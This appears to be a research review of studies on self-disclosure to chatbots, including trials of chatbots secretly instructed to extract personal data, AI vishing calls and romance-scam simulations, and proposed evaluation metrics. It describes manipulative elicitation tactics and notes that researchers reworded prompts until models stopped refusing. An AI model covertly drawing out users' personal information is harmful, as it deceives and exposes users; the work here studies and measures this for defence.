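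People judge this kind of risk poorly in general. *Strangers on a Plane* (John, Acquisti and Loewenstein, 2011) reports four experiments in which people's willingness to reveal sensitive things followed cues that had little to do with the real danger. People admitted more misdeeds on a website that looked frivolous than on one that looked official. They also admitted more when the question was indirect. The researchers asked participants to rate how unethical a behavior was, using one scale if they had done it and another if they hadn't, so their choice of scale revealed the answer. Both effects suggest that people will disclose more in an informal chat window, and more still when a question seems to be about something else. The cues had less effect when the researchers first got participants thinking about privacy, so a privacy reminder at the start of a chat might help.

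Feeling in control can also lead people to disclose more. In *Misplaced Confidences* (2013), Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein found that people who felt more in control of whether their information was published were more willing to reveal sensitive facts, even when this left them more exposed. Control over publication doesn't determine who reads the information or what they do with it. A prominent "delete my data" button might similarly lead users to tell a chatbot more.

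### The privacy paradox

People who say they care about privacy often give personal information away, which researchers call the privacy paradox. In an early example involving a chatbot, Spiekermann, Grossklags and Berendt (2001), in *E-Privacy in 2nd Generation E-Commerce*, asked 171 people about their privacy preferences and then watched them shop online with an animated sales bot. Most said privacy was important to them, but most also answered the majority of the bot's questions, including highly personal ones, whatever concerns they had reported.

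Researchers disagree about whether it is a paradox that people say they value privacy but still disclose personal information. Li, Xiao and Li (2026), in *Disclose with Care*, review work that explains this gap by people's trust in the recipient, their reliance on default settings, their belief that they won't be harmed, and benefits that seem larger than the risks. The legal scholar Daniel Solove goes further in *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox* (2021), arguing that surveys measure how much someone values privacy in general, while behaviour reflects a decision about one risk in one setting. Someone can consistently value privacy and tell a shop what size they wear. Contextual integrity leads to much the same conclusion, since a person can share information freely and still object to where it ends up.

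Solove is right that people's stated concern for privacy need not contradict what they disclose, but that doesn't explain every answer shoppers gave the sales bot, since some of its questions had little to do with the purchase. Shoppers may have answered because replying was easier than refusing, or because they didn't think about it. Whatever the reason, evaluators can learn more about disclosure from what users type than from asking them how careful they are.

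### A computer that confides first

*Intimate Exchanges* (Moon, 2000) tested whether reciprocity works when the other party is plainly a machine. The computer had no face and did not claim to have feelings. In one condition, it offered facts about itself before asking a question. For instance, it mentioned that people rarely used it to its full potential, then asked about the participant's biggest disappointment in life. Participants were more likely to reveal intimate information when the computer had disclosed something first. They also revealed more when the questions started out casual and gradually became intimate, as social penetration theory predicts.

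In a second experiment, an intimate exchange affected how people later behaved towards the computer, which is why the work appeared in a journal of consumer research. Moon was studying how companies could obtain intimate information from customers, and she treated reciprocity as a marketing tool.

Hardly anyone could have believed that the computer was confiding in them. People seem to return a confidence out of habit anyway, perhaps without asking whether it makes sense. Moon's computer gave only facts about computers, but a language model can claim to have had a difficult childhood, and an operator can instruct it to reciprocate users' disclosures, as Zhan and colleagues did with one of their malicious chatbots.

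### Whether anyone is listening

If people confide in machines because machines don't judge them, they should hold back when they believe a human is present. *It's Only a Computer* (Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, 2014) tested the effect of that belief separately from the effect of a human actually being involved. The researchers recruited 239 people through Craigslist for a health-screening interview with an animated on-screen interviewer that nodded and smiled like an attentive listener. They told some participants that a computer program ran the interviewer, and others that it was like a puppet and that a colleague in another room could see and hear them. In each group, a program controlled the interviewer for some participants and a hidden human operator controlled it for the rest.

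Participants who believed they were talking to a computer reported less fear of disclosing and less effort to make a good impression. Whether a human was actually in control affected neither measure, only how usable people found the system. A journal article led by Lucas, apparently on the same experiment, added that observers rated the computer group as more willing to disclose and that the group showed sadness more intensely. USC Today, the University of Southern California's news site, reported that people were more honest about their symptoms when they believed no human was observing.

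Gratch and colleagues analysed only 154 of the experiment's 239 participants, 77 in each group. They dropped sessions in which the hidden operator had found out what the participant believed, as well as participants who hadn't accepted the story they were told. Those who accepted it may have differed from those who didn't, and with a third of the sample gone, random assignment no longer ensures that the two groups are comparable. The main measures were also questionnaires about fear and self-presentation, which don't show how many extra facts anyone revealed.

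The general finding, which is older and better supported, is that people disclose more on computer-administered questionnaires than with traditional methods, especially about things that are illegal, unethical or stigmatised. It comes from a meta-analysis by Weisband and Kiesler, cited by Gratch and colleagues. Weisband and Kiesler suggested that people feel safe from criticism and have the impression that their answers disappear into the computer. That illusion may once have been harmless, but it is dangerous when a chatbot's operator stores every message.

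A questionnaire can't build rapport, so Gratch and colleagues expected people to disclose even more to an interviewer that offered both rapport and apparent privacy. *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms* (Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues, 2017) tested this with American service members who had just returned from Afghanistan. They reported more symptoms of post-traumatic stress to a virtual interviewer than on the official health form, which went on their military records. They also reported more to the interviewer than on an anonymous version of the form. Neither the interviewer nor the anonymous form threatened their careers, so the interviewer's friendly manner is a plausible reason for the difference. A second, larger sample showed a similar effect that fell just short of statistical significance. *Virtual humans elicit socially anxious interactants' verbal self-disclosure* (2010) also concluded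 that socially anxious people can disclose more to virtual humans than to human interviewers.

Ho, Hancock and Miner (2018) found in *Psychological, Relational, and Emotional Effects of Self-Disclosure After Conversations with a Chatbot* that talking about feelings did people about as much good whether they believed they were talking to a chatbot or a person. The 98 participants chatted online about either their feelings or facts, and their partner was in fact always a person. Talking about feelings did them more good than talking about facts. The experiment measured how people felt afterwards, so it doesn't contradict the finding that they hold back less from a machine. It does suggest that people come back to chatbots because confiding in one brings the same relief as confiding in a person.

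### A chatbot compared with a web form

*Tell Me About Yourself* (Xiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) compared a chatbot with a web form, which most companies would otherwise use to get information from customers. The study surveyed American video gamers for a market research firm. A panel company sent half of its candidates a link to the form and the other half a link to the chatbot, which asked the same questions but also acknowledged answers and encouraged people to say more. If someone replied "no opinion", for example, the chatbot said it was sure they had something valuable to add. In all, 282 people finished the chatbot survey and 300 finished the form.

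Both surveys began by asking people to describe themselves in two or three sentences. Among those who finished, 33% of chatbot users gave personal details such as age, gender or marital status, compared with 16% of form users. One man told the chatbot his age, that he was married, and the name of his dog. Chatbot users also covered an average of 5.2 topics about themselves, compared with 3.6 for form users.

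Low-effort answers explain little of the gap. Nine per cent of the completed forms contained only gibberish or irrelevant text, compared with 2.5% of the completed chatbot surveys. If those responses contained no personal details, removing them still leaves roughly 33% of people who finished the chatbot survey giving such details, compared with 17% of those who finished the form. It is harder to rule out that the two groups of finishers were different sorts of people, since only 24% of the qualified people who opened the form finished it, compared with 54% for the chatbot. That possible difference wouldn't matter to someone who wanted the data, because about 18 of every hundred qualified people who opened the chatbot survey finished it and gave personal details, compared with about 4 of every hundred who opened the form.

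Xiao and colleagues suspect that people opened up out of reciprocity, since the chatbot introduced itself before asking them to do the same. They can't confirm this because they tested the chatbot as a whole and didn't vary its features. Novelty could also have contributed, as many participants had never taken a survey by chatbot. Four of the seven authors worked for the company that sold the chatbot. The personal details people shared were also mild, and a gamer who tells a chatbot his age might still refuse to tell it his income.

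### When a human manner backfires

There is evidence that people become more guarded about sensitive matters when a chatbot seems human. Xiao and colleagues cite a study by Sannon and colleagues in which people were less likely to share sensitive information, such as stress about money or health, with a chatbot that had a personality. *When the Interface Is a Face* (Sproull and colleagues, 1996) describes an experiment in which people presented themselves more favorably to a talking face on a screen than to plain text. A face may remind people of being judged, which would remove part of the advantage of talking to a machine.

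A relationship with a chatbot doesn't always deepen as social penetration theory predicts. In *Can We Be Friends with Mitsuku?* (2021), Croes and Antheunis had 118 people talk to the chatbot Mitsuku seven times over three weeks. Self-disclosure and other things that usually accompany a growing friendship tended to decline. Mitsuku relied on prepared replies and couldn't sustain a conversation as a language model can, so people may have grown bored with it. The result is a poor guide to chatbots that remember what users told them in earlier conversations.

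More recent work suggests that how a chatbot is labelled matters as well as how it behaves. In *AI Outperforms Humans in Establishing Interpersonal Closeness in Emotionally Engaging Interactions, But Only When Labelled as Human* (Kleinert et al., 2026), participants exchanged answers to personal questions with a partner. They felt closer to the partner when a language model wrote the replies than when a person did, partly because the model's replies revealed more about their supposed author. This advantage disappeared when the researchers told participants they were talking to an AI.

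These results are easier to reconcile if feeling close to a chatbot and feeling safe from judgement are separate reasons to disclose. A human manner can increase closeness but also remind people that they might be judged. Labelling the chatbot as a machine can reduce that fear but make the conversation feel less like a friendship. Which effect is stronger probably depends on what the chatbot asks. Fear of judgement should matter more for embarrassing facts, such as a drinking problem, while closeness and habit probably matter more for ordinary ones, such as a job or a home town. This is a guess, because no experiment described here varied manner, label and sensitivity together.

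### Letting people take it back

People may also reveal identifying details because they don't notice them. Li and colleagues tested this in 2026 with an interview chatbot that ran mainly on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. It asked 188 Americans about using AI in job interviews, a mildly embarrassing subject, and about their education and work. The interviews were openly for research and participants could skip any question, but the chatbot was instructed to draw out concrete personal stories. After each answer, a separate model call checked whether the chatbot had covered the required follow-up topics. If it hadn't, it had to ask more questions.

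At the end of the interview, a control group of 66 people submitted their transcripts unchanged, and another 62 could edit theirs freely. The remaining 60 could also edit freely, with help from a language model that underlined names, dates, places and other identifying details and offered to replace each with a placeholder or something vaguer, such as "school district" for the name of a particular district. The researchers told both editing groups before the interview that they would be able to edit their transcripts.

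With free editing, identifying details rose by 2.6%, because people corrected typing errors and added information, and only about a fifth of their edits removed any. In the group with suggestions, identifying details fell by 41.2%. The final transcripts contained 0.107 identifying details per message in that group, 0.259 with free editing and 0.247 in the control group. If the percentages and the averages use the same count, the group with suggestions also started with fewer identifying details, about 0.18 per message. The fall within that group is therefore a fairer measure of the tool than the gap between groups. It may still overstate the tool's effect somewhat, since the researchers counted the same kind of detail that the tool was designed to flag.

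People in the two editing groups felt almost equally in control of their privacy, with average ratings of 3.92 and 4.08 out of 5, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Those who edited freely therefore felt protected even though they weren't. This resembles Brandimarte and colleagues' finding that a sense of control can mislead, though there was little sign that it made people reveal much more during the interview. The suggestions also helped least for the participants who had revealed the most. The quarter who had revealed the most details removed 36% of them on average, compared with 62% for the quarter who had revealed the fewest.

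Li and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference. The underlining made people aware of details they had overlooked, and the buttons made removing them almost effortless, so people no longer left the text alone by default. The experiment doesn't show which mattered more. It does show that much of what people had revealed was of little value to them, since they removed it when doing so was easy, and the researchers found no significant loss in the quality of the answers. An evaluator should therefore not assume that users meant to share everything they typed.

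The study had no human interviewer or web form for comparison, so it can't show that the chatbot caused the oversharing. Some of the oversharing was an honest answer to a question about where people had studied. An edit button also wouldn't protect users from a malicious operator, who receives each message the moment the user sends it and has no reason to offer one.

### Why warmth helps both the patient and the extractor

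The best-supported finding about machines is that people reveal more sensitive things to a computer than to a human interviewer. Weisband and Kiesler's meta-analysis covered many studies by different teams, although those studies compared forms and interviews rather than modern chatbots. Reciprocity and the link between liking and disclosure have similar support, but mainly from research on people. Moon's experiments found reciprocity with computers too, and the chatbot survey is consistent with this. Several experiments found effects of context and control, but Acquisti and Loewenstein worked on both the context and the control experiments, and none involved a chatbot. The evidence on human-like chatbots is too mixed to support a general rule.

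None of these mechanisms depends on how the information will be used. A virtual interviewer that nods and sounds concerned may help a soldier admit to nightmares he left off a form, and a doctor can then treat him. A study-advice chatbot with the same manner may lead a student to mention that she has fallen behind on her rent, and the operator can then sell that information to a lender. Both systems seem kind and unable to judge the user, and what they say doesn't show where the information goes.

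In Gratch and colleagues' experiment, some participants believed that no human was listening, although a person was controlling the interviewer from another room. They were as unguarded as those who really were talking to a program. A malicious operator can exploit the same belief by reading the transcript later, and doesn't need to lie, because users tend to assume, without being told, that no human is listening.

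Correcting users' false impression of safety would be a better defence than making chatbots colder. A plain statement of who can read the conversation would not make a chatbot less warm, and John and colleagues' finding that misleading cues have less effect when people think about privacy early on gives some reason to think it would help. Making chatbots colder might reduce what an extractor learns, but it would also make it harder for patients to talk about the symptoms they most need to mention, and a cold chatbot could still ask for an employer's name.

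## How much more do people reveal to a chatbot told to extract information?

People may confide in a chatbot because it is warm and attentive, even if it has no hidden instruction to collect personal information. To measure how much such an instruction adds, researchers have to give it to some chatbots but not others and compare what people reveal to each. Zhan and colleagues at King's College London and the Universitat Politècnica de València did this in a randomised trial with 502 people.

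### The London and Valencia trial

The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They knew only that the study was about their experience of using a chatbot, and they learned the study's real purpose at the end. Each person talked to one chatbot about any subject they liked and then filled in a questionnaire.

The researchers built twelve chatbots by combining three freely downloadable models with four instructions. Two of the models were versions of Meta's Llama 3, one about nine times the size of the other, and the third was a small model from the French company Mistral. Between 40 and 45 people used each chatbot. The instructions produced four kinds of behaviour:

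- The benign chatbot simply chatted with the user.
- The direct chatbot asked openly for personal information at every turn.
- The user-benefit chatbot answered the user's question first and then asked for personal information.
- The reciprocal chatbot did the same, but also offered empathy and emotional support, told short stories about other people's experiences, and promised confidentiality.

All three models refused a plain instruction to ask users for personal information, so the researchers reworded it until the models complied.

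People revealed more to each kind of malicious chatbot than to the benign one. This comparison is based on software that counted the personal details in every conversation, and its counts closely matched a researcher's on a sample. Age, hobbies and country came up most often, followed by gender, nationality and job title. Some people also disclosed health conditions or their income, but less often, perhaps because they were more careful with such facts or because the chatbots asked about them less.

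Most users of the benign chatbot disclosed almost nothing, but in 84.9% of its conversations it rarely asked for personal information. Much of the difference between it and the chatbots told to extract information may therefore come from how often they asked. Neither of the subtler designs collected more than the direct chatbot, which had no instruction to be charming or useful.

Zhan and colleagues expected the user-benefit chatbot to collect the most, on the theory that people trade privacy for help, but it collected about as much as the direct chatbot. The trial was a weak test of that theory because the two groups of users often had much the same experience. In 54.1% of its conversations, the direct chatbot also dealt with the user's request before asking for anything, although nobody had told it to.

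The larger Llama model obtained significantly more personal information than either small model. It often asked several questions at once, and its users were more likely to say that it asked for too much, but they did not rate it as riskier or less trustworthy. The Mistral model obtained the least, probably because it tended to stop asking questions after the first two or three exchanges and only answered them from then on. Models that follow instructions more reliably would probably obtain more.

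### Whether the reciprocal chatbot was the most effective

The paper's abstract describes social strategies like the reciprocal chatbot's as "the most effective", yet the direct and user-benefit chatbots both collected significantly more personal information than the reciprocal one. People's opinions of the chatbots and the truthfulness of their answers explain this discrepancy.

| Chatbot | Personal information collected | Ratings by users | People with a confirmed false answer |
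|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Almost none | The standard for comparison | 3 |
| Direct | The most, level with user-benefit | Riskier and less trusted than benign or reciprocal | 16 |
| User-benefit | The most, level with direct | Riskier than benign or reciprocal, less trusted than benign | 17 |
| Reciprocal | More than benign, less than the other two | No significant difference from benign in trust, or in how relevant and justified its requests seemed | 4 |

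To check for false answers, the researchers sampled 70 people who admitted giving the chatbot fake information and 70 who said theirs was real. They compared what each person had typed with Prolific's records of their age, gender, country and similar details, which was possible only for people who had mentioned such a detail. Of the 41 people they could check who admitted giving fake information, 40 had done so. Of the 20 they could check who said they had been truthful, 17 had given details that matched.

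The direct and user-benefit chatbots account for 33 of the 40 confirmed fakers, or 82.5%, and the reciprocal chatbot for 10%. These shares probably exaggerate the difference in honesty, because people told the direct and user-benefit chatbots more, so they had more chances to lie and the researchers had more to check. But participants in the whole trial also reported faking less with the reciprocal chatbot, so the checking probably doesn't explain all of the difference.

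It doesn't follow that the reciprocal chatbot obtained more *true* information. Let $N$ be the number of details a chatbot collects and $f$ the fraction that are false. The reciprocal chatbot obtains more true details than the direct one only if

$$N_R(1 - f_R) > N_D(1 - f_D).$$

Suppose the direct chatbot collected ten details per person and the reciprocal chatbot collected six, of which 10% were false. The reciprocal chatbot would have collected more true details only if more than 46% of the direct chatbot's details were false. The trial doesn't show which chatbot collected more true details, because the researchers confirmed which people had lied but not what fraction of the details were lies.

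"Most effective" is thus a judgement about several things. The chatbot described this way suits an operator who needs accurate answers and doesn't want users to become suspicious, such as the owner of a companion chatbot who hopes they will return. An operator who wants as many details as possible from a single conversation, and doesn't mind that some are false, would do better with the direct chatbot. An evaluation that only counted details would rank the direct and user-benefit chatbots as the most dangerous, although their users were also the most wary of them.

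Participants' comments help explain the ratings. People expressed discomfort in 33.6% of conversations with the direct chatbot and 19% of those with the user-benefit chatbot. One wrote, "I felt like I was being interrogated." Another had asked for advice on changing jobs and expected questions about skills, but the user-benefit chatbot asked for a name and an age, and the participant had to repeat the original question.

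The three malicious chatbots asked for personal information about equally often. The reciprocal chatbot's questions seemed less excessive because they usually followed from what the user had just said. The study adviser used the same method on the nursing student when it tied each question to her study plan.

Some users found the reciprocal chatbot's stories about other people unnecessary and inauthentic. One user applied the necessity test unprompted, asking why it wanted the information and adding, "You don't need it. You're just an AI." Users complained about the pretence of shared experience, but nobody objected to the supportive tone, which suggests that an operator could remove the stories and keep most of the benefit.

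These results come from one conversation per person in a study run by universities, which people may trust more than an unknown chatbot. But some participants lied about details that Prolific already held and the researchers could look up. They seem to have been protecting themselves from the chatbot much as they might outside a study.

### The web form and the "12.5 times"

Zhan and colleagues also tested whether an ordinary form would work just as well for an operator. They recruited another 50 people and invited them to share details about themselves so that a chatbot could give them a more personal experience. Only 12 (24%) shared anything, but 39 of 40 people (97.5%) who used the user-benefit chatbot on the larger Llama disclosed something, as did 40 of 43 (93%) who used the reciprocal chatbot on the same model.

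Four people also gave false information on the form, including all three who completed every field. Participants told the chatbots stories as well as facts. One who asked the reciprocal chatbot for honeymoon advice also explained when the couple had met, when they would marry, and that a parent opposed the match. The nearest equivalents on the form were remarks such as "I like country music".

The contrast is real, but it overstates the effect of the malicious instruction. The researchers compared the form with the two most successful of their twelve chatbots. The form had a button for continuing without giving any data, whereas someone in a conversation has to ignore or refuse a question. Someone who asks a chatbot for career advice also reveals something about their job by explaining the problem. Xiao and colleagues' survey chatbot had no hidden purpose, yet the share of people who gave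 it personal details was twice the share who gave them to a form. The most useful comparison would be with the share of the benign chatbot's users who disclosed anything, which the paper's text does not give.

One of the paper's comparisons uses a stricter measure for the form than for the two chatbots. The form's 6% is the share of people who completed every field, while the chatbots' 84% and 88% are the shares of direct questions that users answered. A person who left one field of the form blank would not count towards the 6%, but a chatbot user who skipped one question in ten would still score 90%.

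Many readers will know the trial from a different number, the claim that malicious chatbots can get users to reveal "up to 12.5 times more" personal information. It comes from King's College London's press release, *AI Chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* (2025), which doesn't explain which chatbots or averages the figure compares. The figure doesn't appear in the paper's text, the slides that Zhan and colleagues presented at the conference, or HASP Lab's *Malicious LLMs deceive people*, a summary on the researchers' own lab website. The paper shows the amounts for each group only in a chart, without exact values. The team also withheld the conversations because it could not reliably remove every clue to participants' identities, so outsiders can't recalculate the ratio.

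The figure may be a correct calculation from the underlying data, but it can't be traced to a source. Even if someone could reproduce it, it would be unstable, because the benign chatbot's users disclosed close to nothing, and dividing by a number close to zero gives a large result that shifts easily. If they had averaged 0.4 details each and the malicious chatbot's users 5, the ratio would be 12.5. If the benign average were 0.8 instead, the ratio would halve, even though the malicious chatbot had collected just as much. The trial supports the claim that people revealed significantly more to the malicious chatbots, and it is safer to claim only that.

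### Going after one kind of fact

The chatbots in the London and Valencia trial tried to collect any personal information they could. An operator may want specific details, such as the employers, incomes and home towns that the study adviser's operator wanted. Zhang and colleagues, at Tsinghua University in Beijing, tested this kind of targeted elicitation with 84 people in November 2024. Most were university students, and each held nine conversations in Chinese about study, work and everyday life.

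Seven versions of the chatbot sought a particular category of information, and another seven sought personal information of any kind. In each set, four versions used a single tactic each: moving gradually from a harmless topic to a sensitive one, making a false statement for the user to correct, mentioning what other people do, or giving a misleading reason for asking. A fifth picked one of these tactics at random at each turn, and a sixth, called "dynamic", chose based on how willing and able to disclose information the user seemed. The seventh, the baseline, used none of them.

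When the chatbots with tactics pursued a particular category of information, they obtained at least one fact of that kind in 61.7% of conversations, compared with 20.2% for the baseline. The paper's headline figure, a 205.4% increase, comes from this comparison.

The baseline chatbot had the same hidden goal as the others, and it also rewrote its messages to make them seem less intrusive. The study therefore measures how much the tactics add to what such a chatbot already extracts. It had no comparison group that used an honest assistant, and people would presumably have revealed less to one.

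Immediately after reporting a baseline of 20.2%, the paper compares the individual versions with a baseline of 32.7% and does not explain the difference. Measured against 32.7%, the chatbots with tactics were less than twice as successful as the baseline, rather than three times as successful. The success rates of the six versions ranged from 46.2% to 73.3%. If the groups were equal in size, their average would be about 57%, not the reported 61.7%. The tactics seem to have helped, but the size of the improvement depends on which of the paper's numbers one uses.

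Having the chatbot seek a specific kind of information made the most difference for kinds that people don't usually volunteer. The table gives the share of conversations in which people disclosed each kind.

| Kind of information | When the chatbot pursued it | When the chatbot pursued anything |
|---|---|---|
| Lifestyle and behaviour | 98% | 89% |
| Tracking, such as location | 66% | 19% |
| Financial | 60% | 18% |
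| Medical and health | 55% | 20% |
| Social and economic | 53% | 42% |
| Authentication | 44% | 0% |

People talked about their lifestyle whatever the chatbot's target was, so success in that category is little evidence of how well the tactics work. The most alarming figure is the 43.7% for authentication details. Nobody disclosed such details when the chatbot had no particular target, and Zhan and colleagues' chatbots had little success in eliciting them.

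The paper doesn't break this category down, so we can't tell how many of those four in ten people handed over a password. In its example of a successful extraction, a student gave a phone number to a chatbot that offered to set up study reminders. In its example of a failed one, someone refused to reveal a work password because company policy forbade it, and the chatbot dropped the subject at once. Having a firm rule in advance protected this person, who might have revealed the password if they'd had to decide during the conversation.

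The chatbots also obtained more targeted facts per conversation when the subject was study (0.89 on average) or work (0.76) than when it was everyday life (0.54). Zhang and colleagues suggest that study and work offer more natural ways to bring up money or achievements.

### How far to trust the Tsinghua numbers

The study divided 84 participants among 14 groups (two settings with seven versions each), or about six people per group. Each person held nine conversations, but these are not independent tests, because someone who is open in one is likely to be open in the next. Each person supplied about a sixth of a group's conversations, so one person could move the group's success rate by up to 17 percentage points. The least forthcoming participant disclosed at 12.9% of the rate of the most forthcoming. The dynamic chatbot had a success rate of 73.3%, compared with 63.3% for the misleading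 one, but a single talkative participant could produce that gap, so the results don't establish which tactic works best.

Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. The chatbot that mentioned what other people do reportedly succeeded in 53.5% of conversations but obtained an average of only 0.31 targeted facts per conversation. If each success produced at least one such fact, the average could not be below 0.535. One of the two numbers must be wrong or measure something else.

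For chatbots without a particular target, the 60.6% increase the paper reports is in the share of conversations in which people disclosed anything, which rose from 53.5% to 85.9%. The number of facts per conversation rose by less, from 1.73 to 2.26, or about 31%.

Zhang and colleagues found that results barely changed when they used OpenAI's GPT-4o or either of two Alibaba models to plan the attack, which included judging how willing the user was and choosing a tactic. They describe the attack as working equally well with different models, but GPT-4o wrote the final messages in every case. The finding suggests that a small model can choose the tactics, but it doesn't show whether one could also write the messages.

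The researchers counted the facts participants disclosed but, to protect their anonymity, did not check them against any record. They relied on participants' assurances afterwards that the information was genuine. Many people lied to the blunter chatbots in the London and Valencia trial, so some of these facts may well have been invented too.

The claim that users failed to detect the attack is weaker still. It rests on ratings of trust, usability, effort and satisfaction, which are only indirect evidence of whether anyone noticed. When the chatbots had a particular target, neither trust ($p = .15$) nor satisfaction differed significantly between the seven versions, although the paper's text reports significant differences in every rating. With six people per group, even a considerable loss of trust could go undetected. The comparison chatbot was itself a covert extractor, so equal ratings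 would show only that users liked the two about equally.

The participants' own remarks are better evidence. One thought the chatbot was asking for more information to help more effectively, which is the impression its designers wanted to create. Another found it hard to refuse because the chatbot seemed so enthusiastic. Others complained that the conversation kept drifting off topic. These comments show that the disguise worked on some people, but not how many.

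### Automated telephone calls

Fraudsters also obtain personal information by telephone, a practice called vishing (voice phishing). Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024), in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, connected a version of GPT-4 to speech software and had it call 240 people. Each participant played a secretary at an invented company and received three calls. Two callers were harmless, such as a courier asking for the address. The third tried to get the chief executive's direct number, or the secretary's password or social security number. All the information was fictitious.

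The automated caller obtained the information it requested from 124 people, or 52%. The chief executive's number was the easiest to obtain, with 49 successes in 80 calls, followed by the social security number with 40 and the password with 35. These calls were less subtle than the study adviser's questions because the caller asked outright for the information and gave a false identity and reason for calling.

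The researchers ran the experiment four times, with 60 new people and a stronger warning each time. The middle two results in the table follow from the paper's breakdown of failed calls.

| What participants heard beforehand | People who disclosed, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| Behave professionally | 46 |
| Secretaries should not give confidential information to unknown callers | 35 |
| The same, with examples such as passwords and direct numbers | 23 |
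| A video urging care and saying that telephone fraudsters had already targeted the company | 20 |

This result is more encouraging than what Rantamäki and colleagues found when they warned sources about the Scharff technique. Their advice required people to guess what an interviewer already knew, whereas the secretaries only had to remember what to withhold. Even so, a third of the secretaries given the strongest warning disclosed the information.

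Recognising that the caller was a machine gave participants little protection. After the researchers revealed that the callers were automated, 82% of participants said they had realised this immediately or after a few exchanges. Hindsight may have inflated that figure. If it is accurate, though, at least 81 of the 240 participants both realised early on that they were talking to an AI and gave it the sensitive information, because the two groups are too large to overlap by fewer people.

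Figueiredo and colleagues also found that longer calls were slightly less successful, and suggest that a long conversation gives people more time to become suspicious. The difference may also arise because the system was told to end the call once it had reached its goal, which would make successful calls shorter. The average malicious call cost about 39 cents, so an operator could afford many failures.

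The role-play limits what we can conclude from these numbers. A secretary's job is to help callers, and someone reading a made-up password from a screen loses nothing by giving it away. The experiment also had no human callers, so it can't show whether a machine is better or worse than a person at extracting information.

### A week of messages

Research on romance-baiting, a fraud in which someone spends weeks building a friendship or romance with a victim before proposing a fake investment, provides a comparison with people. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked in these operations, many of them victims of trafficking.

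One survivor of a compound in Myanmar described having to collect "key information" in the first few conversations: the target's name, age, job, city, family background, hobbies, daily schedule and investment experience. The team then decided whether the person was worth pursuing. Much of that information is what people most readily told Zhan and colleagues' chatbots. A hobby or a job title helps a fraudster work out who has money and who is lonely, even though it may seem too trivial to protect.

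The researchers then simulated the friendship stage. For seven days, 22 people exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners, believing that both were human. One partner was a person and the other was an AI system that ran mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of participants (about ten people), and the human partners persuaded 18% (about four). Participants also reported trusting the AI significantly more than the human partner, and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages.

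Several things besides the AI's skill at conversation could explain this. The human partners had six hours of training but lacked the months of practice that real scammers have. The AI system checked for long silences and restarted the conversation if the participant seemed open to it, which may have raised its share of the messages. The human partners recommended a puzzle game, while the AI recommended a productivity tool, and they gave different reasons for installing them. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out before the end.

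Gressel and colleagues measured whether people did as they were asked but not how much they revealed, which is the larger gap for the question of disclosure. People who send a chat partner most of their messages and describe it as a good listener have probably told it more about themselves.

### What 2026 has added

The models in these experiments date from 2023 to early 2025, and no human experiment appears to have measured how much more people disclose when a 2026 model is instructed to extract personal information. Two recent studies address related questions. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) examines whether people reveal more to an assistant that can refer to earlier conversations. Its main experiment used simulated users, which are language models playing people with assigned profiles, and a pilot with eight human participants checked whether the effect also occurred in people.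 The study varied the assistant's memory, which an honest chatbot might also have, and eight people are too few to estimate the size of the effect reliably.

*Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) tested whether people could recognise a synthetic voice by having them listen to human and AI voices reading the opening lines of scam calls. The recordings never requested personal data, so the study did not measure what people would reveal to such a voice.

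Two findings suggest that newer models would be better at extraction. The larger Llama collected more than the smaller one, and the reciprocal chatbot's main advantage was that its questions fitted the conversation, which a more capable model should manage more easily. Newer models might also refuse such instructions more often, but an operator could still download and use Llama 3, which drew so much personal information from people in the London and Valencia trial.

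## What should an evaluation count, and how accurately?

In the London and Valencia trial, the direct chatbot collected more personal information than the reciprocal one, but Zhan and colleagues called the reciprocal strategy more effective because people trusted it more and lied to it less. Evaluators can avoid arguing over a result like this by deciding beforehand what to count. A test of covert elicitation can measure attempts (the chatbot's efforts to obtain personal facts), disclosures (the facts the user states) and concealment (here, how much the user underestimates what she has given away).

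The study adviser in the invented example made three attempts and obtained three facts. If the nursing student later remembered giving only her income, she would have given the other two facts without realising it.

A chatbot can score high on one of these measures and low on another. If the student had dodged every question, there would have been three attempts and no disclosures. In the experiment by Granhag and colleagues with groups of three sources, the Scharff technique and direct questioning did not differ in how many new facts they elicited. But sources underestimated how much they had revealed under the Scharff technique and overestimated it under direct questioning.

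Evaluators cannot treat the number of elicitation attempts as a measure of their effect. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 people discussed everyday problems with a chatbot, which in some conditions had a hidden aim. The researchers measured how much each person's beliefs changed and scored the conversations with four existing automated methods for detecting manipulation or persuasion. The scores did not correlate with the size of the change in belief. The study measured beliefs rather than disclosures, but it suggests that a count of manipulative-looking messages may not measure harm.

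### Counting attempts

Let $a$ be the number of chatbot messages that seek a personal fact the task doesn't require, and $m$ the total number of chatbot messages. The attempt rate is

$$A = \frac{a}{m}.$$

Dividing by $m$ keeps a chatbot from scoring higher just because its conversations are longer. A message can count as an attempt even if it doesn't contain a question. Evaluators should also record which fact the chatbot was trying to learn in each attempt, so they can distinguish persistence, such as three attempts to learn one user's income, from breadth, such as single attempts to learn three different facts.

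A low attempt rate isn't always reassuring. A skilled chatbot may learn the user's income at the first attempt and have no reason to try again, while a clumsy one may try five times and fail. Evaluators therefore need to consider the attempt rate alongside the disclosures.

### Counting disclosures

Evaluators first need a list of categories of personal information. Zhan and colleagues used 103, from names to bank codes, which they drew from sources such as the GDPR and American health privacy law. Zhang and colleagues used six broad categories. A user's address might count as three items on a long list (street, city and country) but only one on a short list, so totals are comparable only if the evaluators used the same list.

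Evaluations also need a rule for repetition, or a student who mentions her warehouse four times will seem to have disclosed four times as much. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), which tests how well assistants ask about vague requests, has a suitable rule. Its simulated user reveals a hidden detail only when a question matches it, and the assistant gets no credit for asking about the same detail again. A more precise version of an earlier fact should probably count as new, though, since an operator learns much more from "Carlisle" than from "up north".

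If a chatbot targets a particular kind of fact, evaluators should count those facts separately. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the chatbot that mentioned what other people do collected the most personal facts overall, 3.71 per conversation, but only 0.31 of the targeted kind. The "dynamic" chatbot collected fewer overall (3.24) but more of the targeted kind (1.02). The 0.31 figure is doubtful, but the example shows how a ranking can depend on which facts are counted.

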